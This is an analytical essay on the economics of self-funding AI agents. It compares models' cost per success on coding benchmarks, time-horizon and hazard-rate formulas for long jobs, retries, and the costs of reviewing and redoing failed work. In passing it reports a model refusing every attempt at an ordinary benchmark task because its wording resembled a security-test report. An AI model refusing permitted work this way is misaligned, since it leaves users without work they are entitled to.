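|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | $0.91 | $0.02 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 | $3.31 | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | about $33 | $0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |

Each success with Luna cost about a sixty-fifth as much as one with Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 solved 12 more runs than Luna for an extra $74, or about $6 per extra success. Compared with GLM 5.3 Flash, its extra successes cost about $12 each. So for an agent limited by how many customers it has, Fable 5.1 is the best of these five models on any similar job that pays more than $12, as most paid programming work probably does.

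That result depends on the default settings. When Kryukov and Petrov raised Luna's reasoning effort, its success rate went from 73% to about 86%, and then to 89% at a still higher setting, where a full pass through the tasks cost $2.34. Fable 5.1 leads that version of Luna by only about two runs, and each extra success costs roughly $35. The lead may not be real, because three runs of the same task are not independent trials. For that reason, Kryukov and Petrov advise readers to treat the scores as 21 observations with about five points of noise. On small programming jobs, a cheap model at a higher reasoning setting looks very competitive.

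Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) covers more models on 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. MiMo V2.6 Flash solved 76.4% at 2 cents per task, GPT-5.6 Luna 79.0% at 5 cents, and Claude Opus 5.5 87.6% at 50 cents. If failures carry no extra cost, MiMo earns the most per attempt on jobs that pay up to about $1, Luna on jobs that pay between about $1 and $5, and Opus 5.5 on jobs that pay more. Claude Fable 5.1 would not be the most profitable choice at any job price, because it cost $3.07 per task and solved slightly fewer tasks than Opus 5.5.

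Small models sometimes do poorly on cost per success. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning cost only a cent per task, half as much as MiMo, but solved 10.9% of tasks, a seventh as many. Each success therefore cost about 9 cents, compared with less than 3 cents for MiMo.

Vals AI also timed the runs, and the cheap models were not reliably faster. MiMo took 13.5 minutes per task, Opus 5.5 about 6.4 and Luna 5.9. On $10 jobs, an agent with a long queue of work would therefore earn less than half as much per hour with MiMo as with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 earns more per attempt than Luna once a job pays about $5, but because Luna is slightly faster, Opus 5.5 earns more per hour only once a job pays about $17.

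Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that more expensive models in an earlier generation were often no more accurate. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. For each benchmark they plotted accuracy against cost and drew the Pareto frontier, the boundary formed by the best combinations of the two. They included mixtures of two models, such as one handling 30% of tasks and the other the rest. With no failure cost, the most profitable model per attempt lies on this boundary whatever the job pays, and the slope between neighbouring models gives their switching price.

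The most expensive model tested was on the boundary in only one of nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven, and its tokens cost less than a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1's. But being on the boundary doesn't make a model good value for every job. Gemini 2.0 Flash was often there because it was the cheapest way to get anything right.

The program around the model also affects the result. On one web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that one combination of model and program cost nine times as much as another, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Vals AI tested Opus 4.8 with two programs. The model solved 71.9% of tasks at $2.41 per task with one and 69.7% at $0.97 with the other. On jobs that pay less than about $64, an agent earns more per attempt with the cheaper program, so it may be able to cut its costs substantially without changing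 its model.

### Harder jobs

Small models' success rates fall more than large models' as tasks get harder. Terminal-Bench released a harder set of 74 tasks in July and compared models on the old and new sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 75.7% to 14.3%, and Claude Fable 5's fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. Luna succeeded 90% as often as Fable 5 on the old tasks but only 42% as often on the new ones.

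Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives costs for newer models on a revised, 66-task version of the hard set. The total bill was about $100 for GPT-6 Luna, which solved 16.4%, about $600 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which solved 58.2%, and about $4,700 for Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 64.8%. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each task, or 330 in all. On that assumption, each extra success costs about $4 when moving from Luna to Sol and nearly $190 when moving from Sol to Opus 5.5.

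Luna has the lowest cost per success of the three, but when customers are scarce, Sol is clearly the better choice for any job worth more than a few dollars. The case for Opus 5.5 is much less certain because each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the switching price could be anywhere from about $110 to more than $500. Spending more also doesn't guarantee success. Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $9,600, twice as much as Opus 5.5, and solved 12.4%.

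A switching price can also be useful where nobody has measured success rates. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) reports the cost of real coding tasks that its users gave to agents. In November, the median task cost $33.11 with Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting and $2.17 with Gemini 4 Carbon. To justify the difference on a $100 job, Fable 5.2's success rate would have to be 31 percentage points higher, which is impossible if Carbon already succeeds more than 69% of the time. On a $1,000 job, about three points would be enough. The median doesn't show how much tasks vary, and users may give different models different work, but the gap is so large that Fable 5.2 seems unlikely to be the right model for routine $100 jobs.

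### When another attempt doesn't help

The derivation of c/p assumes that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. But a model can't do some jobs however often it tries, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. Erol and colleagues treat the cost per success on such a job as infinite, while a cost per success based on an average success rate hides the jobs the model can't do.

Suppose the small model from the $100 example succeeds 40% of the time on half the jobs and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 20%. If the agent attempts each job only once, its successes still cost $2.50 each. But suppose each customer allows up to ten attempts.

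| Ten attempts with the small model | Same chance on every job | Half the jobs impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 89% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $6.28 |
| Expected profit per customer | $87 | $47 |

A single attempt with the large model makes $60. Ten attempts with the small model easily make more than that if its failures are random, but less if half the jobs are beyond its ability.

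Real results look more like the right-hand column. Terminal-Bench lists how often GPT-5.5 solved each task in five tries. Among 18 alphabetically consecutive tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 12 every time, three some of the time and three never, for a success rate of 74%. If every attempt had the same 74% chance of success, it would have solved about four tasks every time and almost certainly every task at least once.

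Failures in *Agents on Rails* also clustered on particular tasks. Fable 5.1 failed five of its 63 runs, three of them on one task that it never solved. Claude Fable 5 refused all three attempts at a task whose wording resembled a report on a security test, so more attempts with the same instructions would probably have failed too. Fable 5.1 completed that task when given the same wording.

Each failure should therefore lower an agent's estimate of its chances. In the example with impossible jobs, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 20% to 15% after one failure and to about 3% after five. At 50 cents an attempt, a $100 job is worth retrying until the ninth failure, provided the agent can recognise a success without asking the customer. An agent using a model that costs $10 per attempt should give up much sooner, because another try is only worthwhile if it has at least a 10%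 chance of success.

### The expenditure horizon

Some work has no clear point of success, only better and worse results. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents on such work by their "expenditure horizon", the budget with which an agent and a person would each achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. To estimate the human cost, it interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six changes that together cut the training time by 9.8%. It also had an AI model read the code for other changes and estimate how much effort they took. METR settled on about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

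It then ran six models as agents, all starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 GPUs for experiments. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so METR re-ran the agents' solutions more than 40 times to separate real gains from lucky measurements.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so a customer would have received no real improvement.

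For an agent that charges the human rate, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which its profit falls to zero. Opus 4.8 ended with a gain of about 1.5%, worth roughly $3,750 at $2,500 per 1%. If it had spent the full $10,000, it would have lost more than $6,000. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of the gain was good enough to accept, which would cut the income to $2,250. An agent charging the human rate should stop well before its horizon, once another dollar of spending adds less than a dollar of income.

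Starting again would not let the agent earn the early gains a second time. METR compares optimization to picking apples. An agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has picked those, a second run finds little more, though a person can reach other kinds. This is the same problem as retrying an impossible job, except that here the job becomes impossible partway through.

The dollar figures are uncertain, mainly because the human cost is uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The result for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 doesn't depend on the human cost, since they had no improvement to sell. The contest is also unusually hard, because people had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. A typical client's code probably has many more easy improvements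 left.

Experiments on the GPUs made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even a free model would save only $1,000 to $3,000 on a $10,000 run. METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments and that a better setup would cost much less, but doubts that it would raise the largest gain an agent could reach. On work like this, a cheaper model is worth using only if it wastes no more experiments than an expensive one.

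## How errors add up over long jobs

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100). At Stakenborg's 80 steps per human-equivalent hour, 100 steps is about an hour and a quarter of work. The examples so far used a single success rate for each model, but success rates fall as jobs get longer, usually faster for small models, so which model is better can depend on the length of the job.

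### Step by step

Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, whatever happened before, and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of completing n steps is then q^n. Setting this equal to s and solving for n gives the longest job the agent can complete with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(q)

| Success per step | Steps at which half of jobs succeed | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
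| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When the per-step success rate q is close to 1, an agent that halves its error rate can take on jobs roughly twice as long. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing a ten-step job from 90% to 99%, and a 500-step job from 0.7% to 61%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can keep doing a very easy task. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model only had to repeat this step correctly, with no outside knowledge or planning required.

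The seven models had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. Five were nearly perfect on the first step, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time by turn 15. A constant error rate can't explain this drop, because it would have to be about 4.5% per turn, far higher than Qwen3-32B's error rate at the start.

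To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long record causes some errors by itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters mostly avoided this decline. Adding wrong answers to the record made further mistakes more likely, even for the largest models tested without reasoning.

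Letting the models reason before answering fixed this second problem. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Removing old turns from the record also helped, but telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. Trimming the record could therefore reduce an agent's mistakes as well as its token bill. Turning off a small model's reasoning to save money looks especially risky on long jobs.

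Sinha and colleagues also measured how many of these additions reasoning models could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%. That difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step made the feasible job 18 times as long. These are 2025 models, and a few lines of code would do the sums perfectly, so the exact lengths are a poor guide to what an agent can sell today.

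### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing models, because one model may need 20 steps for work that takes another 60. Ord's model, set out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), uses human-equivalent hours instead. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent still on track has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of the job. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the time horizon T50 plays the part of the half-life. For a job of L human-equivalent hours, the success rate is

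p = 2^(−L/T50)

The agent succeeds 50% of the time on jobs as long as its horizon, 25% of the time on jobs twice that long, and 12.5% of the time on jobs three times that long. It succeeds 80% of the time on jobs about a third as long as its horizon, but reaches 99% only on jobs about a seventieth as long.

Ord offered this as a default assumption, because it is the simplest one and fits METR's data reasonably well. Gus Hamilton then tried the Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes, which allows the failure rate to change as the job goes on. It adds a shape parameter, κ:

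p = 2^(−(L/T50)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. The failure rate falls during the job if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. By February 2026, Ord had accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably declines. He gives a typical κ of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

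The table compares the two formulas and the logistic curve that METR fits, all for an agent with a five-hour horizon. The curve's slope is the average for METR's original tasks, taken from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* At that slope, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the job doubles in length.

| Job length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | METR's logistic curve |
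|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 5.1% | 14% |

The curves nearly agree up to about twice the horizon and then diverge. If the agent pays $3.38 per human-equivalent hour, as calculated for Claude Opus 4.8, each attempt at the 40-hour job costs $135. The cost per success is about $34,600 with a constant hazard, $2,600 with the Weibull formula and $950 with the logistic curve. If the job pays $1,200, it is worth attempting only if the logistic curve is right.

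It isn't clear from the data which curve is right. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve and most of the logistic ones did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that separate estimates of each model's slope are very noisy. The prediction also depends on κ. The agent would complete 9% of 40-hour jobs if κ is 0.6, but only 1% if it is 0.9.

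The Weibull and logistic curves also differ for very short jobs. According to Ord, the job length for 99% success is a twentieth as long under the Weibull formula as under the logistic curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull formula, mainly because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he thinks the true figure is deeply uncertain. Ord's original formula, which assumes a constant hazard, looks wrong for at least one recent model. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so the formula predicts 80% success on jobs of nearly four hours, while METR's own curve puts 80% success at only a little over one hour.

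### Why long jobs aren't hopeless

κ could be below 1 because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works or, as Zhao points out, because the failure rate is constant within each job but differs between jobs.

Suppose the agent has a one-hour horizon on half of all jobs and a ten-hour horizon on the other half. It completes almost none of the ten-hour jobs of the first kind and half of those of the second kind, or 25% overall. A constant hazard fitted to that figure would predict 6% success on 20-hour jobs, but the agent actually completes 12.5%. The actual rate is higher because almost all the agent's successes on long jobs come from the kind it is good at, not because it becomes steadier as a job goes on.

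Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same task, which can help separate the two explanations. None of the main analyses showed the failure rate falling as a task went on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the results suggested that the rate rises, but only if we assume that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

Zhao then tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, using the same first 24 steps in a 24-step task and a 48-step task. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Another open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31 percentage points worse on 48 steps when they were the first half of a 96-step task than when they were the whole task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B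 and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task, which is one reason to split long jobs into checked pieces.

The experiment tested two fairly small models doing arithmetic without tools, so agents on real jobs may behave differently. But it is good evidence against assuming that an agent becomes more reliable as a job goes on. The Weibull formula is still useful for estimating how often agents succeed at jobs of a given length, because that estimate doesn't depend on why the curve flattens.

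The reason does matter for retries. They help little if the agent can do a few 40-hour jobs reliably and most not at all.

### When the large model becomes cheaper

On a short enough job, a small model usually costs less per success than a large one. As jobs get longer, its success rate falls faster than the large model's, until it needs so many attempts that the large model is cheaper.

To find that length, let c be the cost per human-equivalent hour and assume that an attempt costs cL. (This is roughly true if a program keeps summarising the record.) With a constant hazard,

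cost per success = cL × 2^(L/T50)

The two models cost the same per success when

c_small × 2^(L/T_small) = c_large × 2^(L/T_large)

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives the crossover length:

L = log2(c_large / c_small) / (1/T_small − 1/T_large)

Suppose the large model costs 20 times as much per hour, close to the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that the horizons are ten hours and one hour. The crossover is then 4.32/0.9, or 4.8 hours. Under the Weibull formula with the same κ for both models, it is

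L = [log2(c_large / c_small) / (T_small^(−κ) − T_large^(−κ))]^(1/κ)

With κ at 0.7, this comes to about 11 hours. The small model therefore looks cheaper per success on jobs several times longer than its horizon.

But the small model hardly ever succeeds on these jobs. At the crossover, the large model costs 20 times as much per attempt and succeeds 20 times as often, so the small model's success rate can't be higher than 5%. With a constant hazard, the small model succeeds 3.6% of the time and the large one 72%, so the agent would need an average of 28 attempts with the small model per good result. With the Weibull formula, the rates are 2.4% and 47%, and the average rises to 42 attempts. Checking those attempts by hand could easily cost more than the agent saves on tokens.

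If the customer allows only one attempt, the large model becomes the better choice on much shorter jobs. If a job pays $30 per human-equivalent hour, and tokens cost $6.76 per hour for the large model and $0.36 for the small one, the large model costs $6.40 more per hour of work. It therefore earns more if its success rate is at least 21 percentage points higher. If the large model has a horizon of ten hours and the small one has a horizon of one hour, the gap reaches that size on jobs longer than about 24 minutes under a constant hazard, or 20 minutes under the Weibull formula.

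The choice of formula more than doubles the crossover for an agent that can retry freely, but barely changes it for one that gets a single attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the 20-minute figure is only a rough guide. A small model may do better on half-hour jobs than either formula predicts.

### Price cuts and longer horizons

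Halving the price per hour halves the cost per success on every job. Doubling the horizon lowers that cost slightly on short jobs and by a very large amount on long ones, because the horizon is in the exponent of the cost formula.

Under a constant hazard, a model with a one-hour horizon needs an average of 256 attempts to complete an eight-hour job. Halving the model's price halves the cost per success. Doubling its horizon instead reduces the average to 16 attempts and cuts the cost per success by 94%. The improvement is smaller under the Weibull formula, from about 20 attempts to 6, but it still saves more than halving the price would.

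On a half-hour job, the same doubling of the horizon would cut the cost per success by only 16%. Doubling the horizon saves more than halving the price only when the job is more than twice as long as the original horizon, or about four times as long under the Weibull formula. An agent should therefore care a lot about token prices if it does short, routine jobs, and more about the horizon if it takes on long projects.

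Cutting a small model's price also does little to make it suitable for long jobs. In the example with horizons of one and ten hours, making the small model ten times cheaper moves the crossover from 4.8 to 8.5 hours. At 8.5 hours, the small model succeeds about once in 360 attempts. Doubling its horizon at the original price moves the crossover further, to 10.8 hours.

### Current horizons

METR's original tasks are now too short to measure the best models' horizons well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% horizon using tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours. By March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, but none took longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

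In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, though METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The much longer tasks in METR's November update are meant for models like this. The horizon of about a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models is therefore plausible but imprecise.

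Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on how METR calculates it. Leaving out public tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR also found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Its occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the point where the curve crosses 50% to longer tasks.

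The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. One way of correcting for this noise would cut the horizons of leading models by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

The evidence for open-weight models is much older. METR has measured several, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and, in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. Every model it added to its chart from then until May 2026 was closed. An agent choosing among the open-weight models of late 2026 has to estimate their time horizons some other way.

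One way to estimate small models' horizons is from their lag behind the frontier. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, a model eight months behind the frontier would have a quarter of its horizon. Suppose, hypothetically, that the large model has a 12-hour horizon and the small one a three-hour horizon, with token bills again of $6.76 and $0.36 per human-equivalent hour, respectively. If the agent can retry freely, the small model would be cheaper per success on jobs up to about 17 hours long with a constant hazard, and up to nearly 50 hours with the Weibull formula. If the agent gets one attempt per customer and earns $30 an hour, the large model would earn more on jobs longer than about an hour and a half.

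So a cheap model that is only a few months behind looks viable for jobs that take about an hour. It looks much worse for jobs that take days, and starting a business is more like one very long job than a series of short ones.

### Work outside software

These horizons come almost entirely from software tasks. In a July 2025 comparison of different fields, METR found that leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, maths and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Computer use has improved a lot since then, as GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 shows, but a horizon measured in one field is still a poor guide to another.

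If both models' horizons are shorter by the same factor in some field, the crossover length is shorter by that factor too. If the large model's horizon were one hour instead of ten, and the small model's six minutes instead of one hour, the crossover would fall from 4.8 hours to 29 minutes. The large model therefore becomes the better choice at shorter job lengths in fields that are harder for AI.

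The most pessimistic figures come from inside AI companies. Naam compares a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmarks for September 2026, with internal estimates that are 133 times shorter at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times shorter at Google (about 9 minutes). A model that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute jobs would have a 50% horizon of 37 minutes under a constant hazard, or about an hour under the Weibull formula with κ at 0.7. An agent entering a new market might sensibly begin with jobs of less than an hour, even if freelance work is easier to hand over.

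In some work, longer tasks are not much harder. When METR looked at questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If each minute of video added the same chance of failure, accuracy would have dropped far more. It probably didn't because a question about a long video often needs no more steps than one about a short video. Errors add up only when a longer job involves more steps that all have to go right.

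Pay isn't a reliable sign of difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with what the job paid. If that is still true of newer models, an agent on a small model could do well by looking for jobs that pay a lot for their difficulty, rather than taking only the lowest-paid ones.

### Recovering from errors

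The calculation that opened with 99% per step assumes that every mistake is fatal. Real agents can run their code, see it fail and fix it. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps are then fatal, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs only half its mistakes, the chance is 61%. (Both figures ignore the extra steps that repairs take.)

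This is a strong objection to judging agents by their accuracy per step, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task success leaves out self-correction. It is much weaker against the formulas that use time horizons. METR scores the finished task, so a model that repairs its mistakes gets full credit, and its horizon already reflects that ability.

Being able to recover from errors helps on a paid job only if the agent notices them. A failed software test is easy to notice, but a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted may not be, because the work can still pass every test the agent thinks to run. METR found that even Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. A small model is therefore safer for a long job when the customer supplies tests than when the customer supplies only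 a description.

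## The cost of checking, redoing and refunding failed work

A failed job can cost far more than its tokens. Somebody has to spot the bad work and redo it, and the customer may demand compensation or go elsewhere next time. Most of the comparisons so far set the failure cost, k, to zero, which favours small models because they fail more often.

### Who pays

Some of these costs fall on the agent and others on the customer. Only what the agent pays belongs in its accounts.

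| Cost | Who bears it | Where it goes in the agent's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks work before delivery | Agent | c, since it checks good work too |
| Customer checks work after delivery | Customer | Nowhere |
| Agent redoes the job | Agent | Another attempt, at cost c |
| Customer redoes it or hires someone else | Customer | k, but only if the agent has to pay for it |
| Refund | Agent | Mostly counted already, as the lost payment V |
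| Penalty or compensation | Agent | k |
| Lost future custom | Agent | k |

Refunds are easy to count twice. The profit formula already counts no revenue from a failed job, so returning a $100 prepayment doesn't add another $100 to k. k includes only money the agent can't recover, such as payment fees.

When work fails, a customer can lose the time spent reviewing it as well as the price of doing the job again. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a staff writer who asked Claude Opus 4.5 for an article based on survey data. The writer gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, and still preferred to start from scratch.

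### The break-even success rate

Expected profit per attempt is pV − c − (1 − p)k. Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in p gives p(V + k) = c + k, so the break-even success rate is

p* = (c + k)/(V + k)

Take the $100 job again, with attempts that cost $0.50 on the small model and $10 on the large one.

| Failure cost | Break-even rate, small model | Break-even rate, large model |
|---|---|---|
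| $0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| $10 | 9.5% | 18% |
| $50 | 34% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 55% |
| $500 | 83% | 85% |

To break even with the small model, the large model has to succeed 20 times as often if failures add no cost, but only 1.2 times as often if each failure costs $50. The small model still saves $9.50 per attempt, but that saving matters less as the failure cost k grows, because k is the same for both models.

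In the earlier example, the small model succeeded 20% of the time and made $19.50 per attempt. If each failure also costs $50, the small model loses $20.50 per attempt, while the large model, which succeeds 70% of the time, still makes $45. The small model loses money once a failure costs more than about $24, and the large one only above $200.

The switching price also changes. The large model now earns more per attempt if

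V + k > (c_L − c_S)/(p_L − p_S)

The right-hand side is still $19. If a failure costs more than that, the large model is better than the small one whatever the job pays, although if the job pays very little, turning it down is better than using either model.

### The price of error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the "price of error" as the amount a user would pay to avoid a mistake. For each model, they add the cost of its tokens to the price of its errors, then look for the model with the lowest total. The total can also include a charge for waiting.

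One test compared six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition maths problems, at June 2025 prices. The three models that reasoned at length before answering made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question.

According to the abstract and conclusion, the reasoning models are the better choice once a mistake costs more than $0.01. The results section and its chart give $0.20 instead. Both thresholds are low. If redoing a question takes a person five minutes, the mistake costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour. If waiting is also priced, at up to $5 a minute, the threshold rises to about $10.

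When a self-supporting agent fails a job, it loses the payment, V, and also pays the failure cost, k, so its price of error is V + k. On a $100 job with a $50 failure cost, the price of error is $150, far above any of these thresholds. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available.

I'd expect that advice to hold for many jobs, but the experiment is thin support for it.

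The questions all had numerical answers, the models may have seen some of them in training, and another AI model marked the answers. The comparison is also between reasoning and non-reasoning models, not large and small ones. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had lower token prices than any of the three non-reasoning models. Agent tasks also cost much more to run than single questions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, each extra success from switching from GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Opus 5.5 cost nearly $190, so Opus 5.5 is worth using there only if the price of error is higher than that.

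The price of error can also be much smaller than the harm. In their example of a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson assume a malpractice payout of $500,000. Their other inputs imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the average error costs the doctor $333, and patients bear the rest of the harm. An agent whose customers rarely claim compensation would likewise have a low k, however much damage its mistakes did.

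### Reviewing and redoing professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to price review and rework, collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare models' work with that of human professionals. On the 220 public tasks, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to complete a task. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86.

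They then imagined a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With M for the cost of running the model, R for review, H for the human's work and w for the model's win rate, the expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

The win rate is how often graders preferred the model's work to the professional's. In the table, a figure below 1 means using the model costs more than doing without it. The model costs are $361 divided by the paper's ratios.

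| Model | Cost of running it once | Win rate | Saving, one try | Saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | 12.5% | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | $0.29 | 29.1% | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | $0.75 | 35.2% | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | 39.0% | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 looks 474 times cheaper than the professional if review is left out, but the saving on one try falls to 15% once review is counted. GPT-4o costs 7 cents and would lose money even if it were free. The break-even win rate is (M + R)/H, where M is the cost of the model, R the cost of review and H the cost of the professional. It is about 24%, and review accounts for nearly all of it.

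Here the customer does the checking, but its cost affects whether the agent gets hired. If the agent charges $100 for each accepted piece of work, a customer who reviews everything and redoes the rejects would spend an average of about $345 per task with GPT-5 and $371 with o4-mini. Doing the task by hand costs $361, so customers would hire only the agent running GPT-5. Both agents could easily cover their token bills with the $100 fee.

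The assumption that every rejected piece needs a full redo is harsh. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated GPT-5's effect on speed with repair times from zero to a full redo, and found that work was 1.12 to 3.56 times as fast. Even a perfect model could not exceed the upper limit, because review alone takes 27% of the professional's time.

A figure around the middle seems most likely. When other experts graded a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, and most of the rest as usable. If customers redid only that 29%, they would redo at most 18% of all tasks, and the work would go about 2.2 times as fast.

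Rare disasters could still outweigh all of this. The experts called roughly 3% of the losing work catastrophic, which is up to 1.8% of everything GPT-5 delivered. If each catastrophe cost a hypothetical $10,000, that would add at most about $180 to the average $361 task, and an agent with small savings might not survive one. Patwardhan and colleagues leave such costs out of their calculation.

### How much checking is worthwhile

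An agent can check its own work before a customer sees it. Lijo treats this as a search in which every minute of looking has the same chance of finding a defect that is still there. The best time to stop depends on how often the work is wrong. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

average time to find a defect / (cost of a missed defect − cost of repairing it)

with everything measured in minutes. In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to sort out if it reaches the customer. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%.

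Above the threshold, every tenfold increase in the error rate adds about 11.5 minutes of checking. A model that is wrong 2% of the time needs about 4 minutes, and one that is wrong 20% of the time needs about 16. At $60 an hour, the extra checking costs $11.50, more than the small model saves in the $100 example. The small model therefore costs the agent more overall, even though defects get through at the same rate, 0.85%, with either model.

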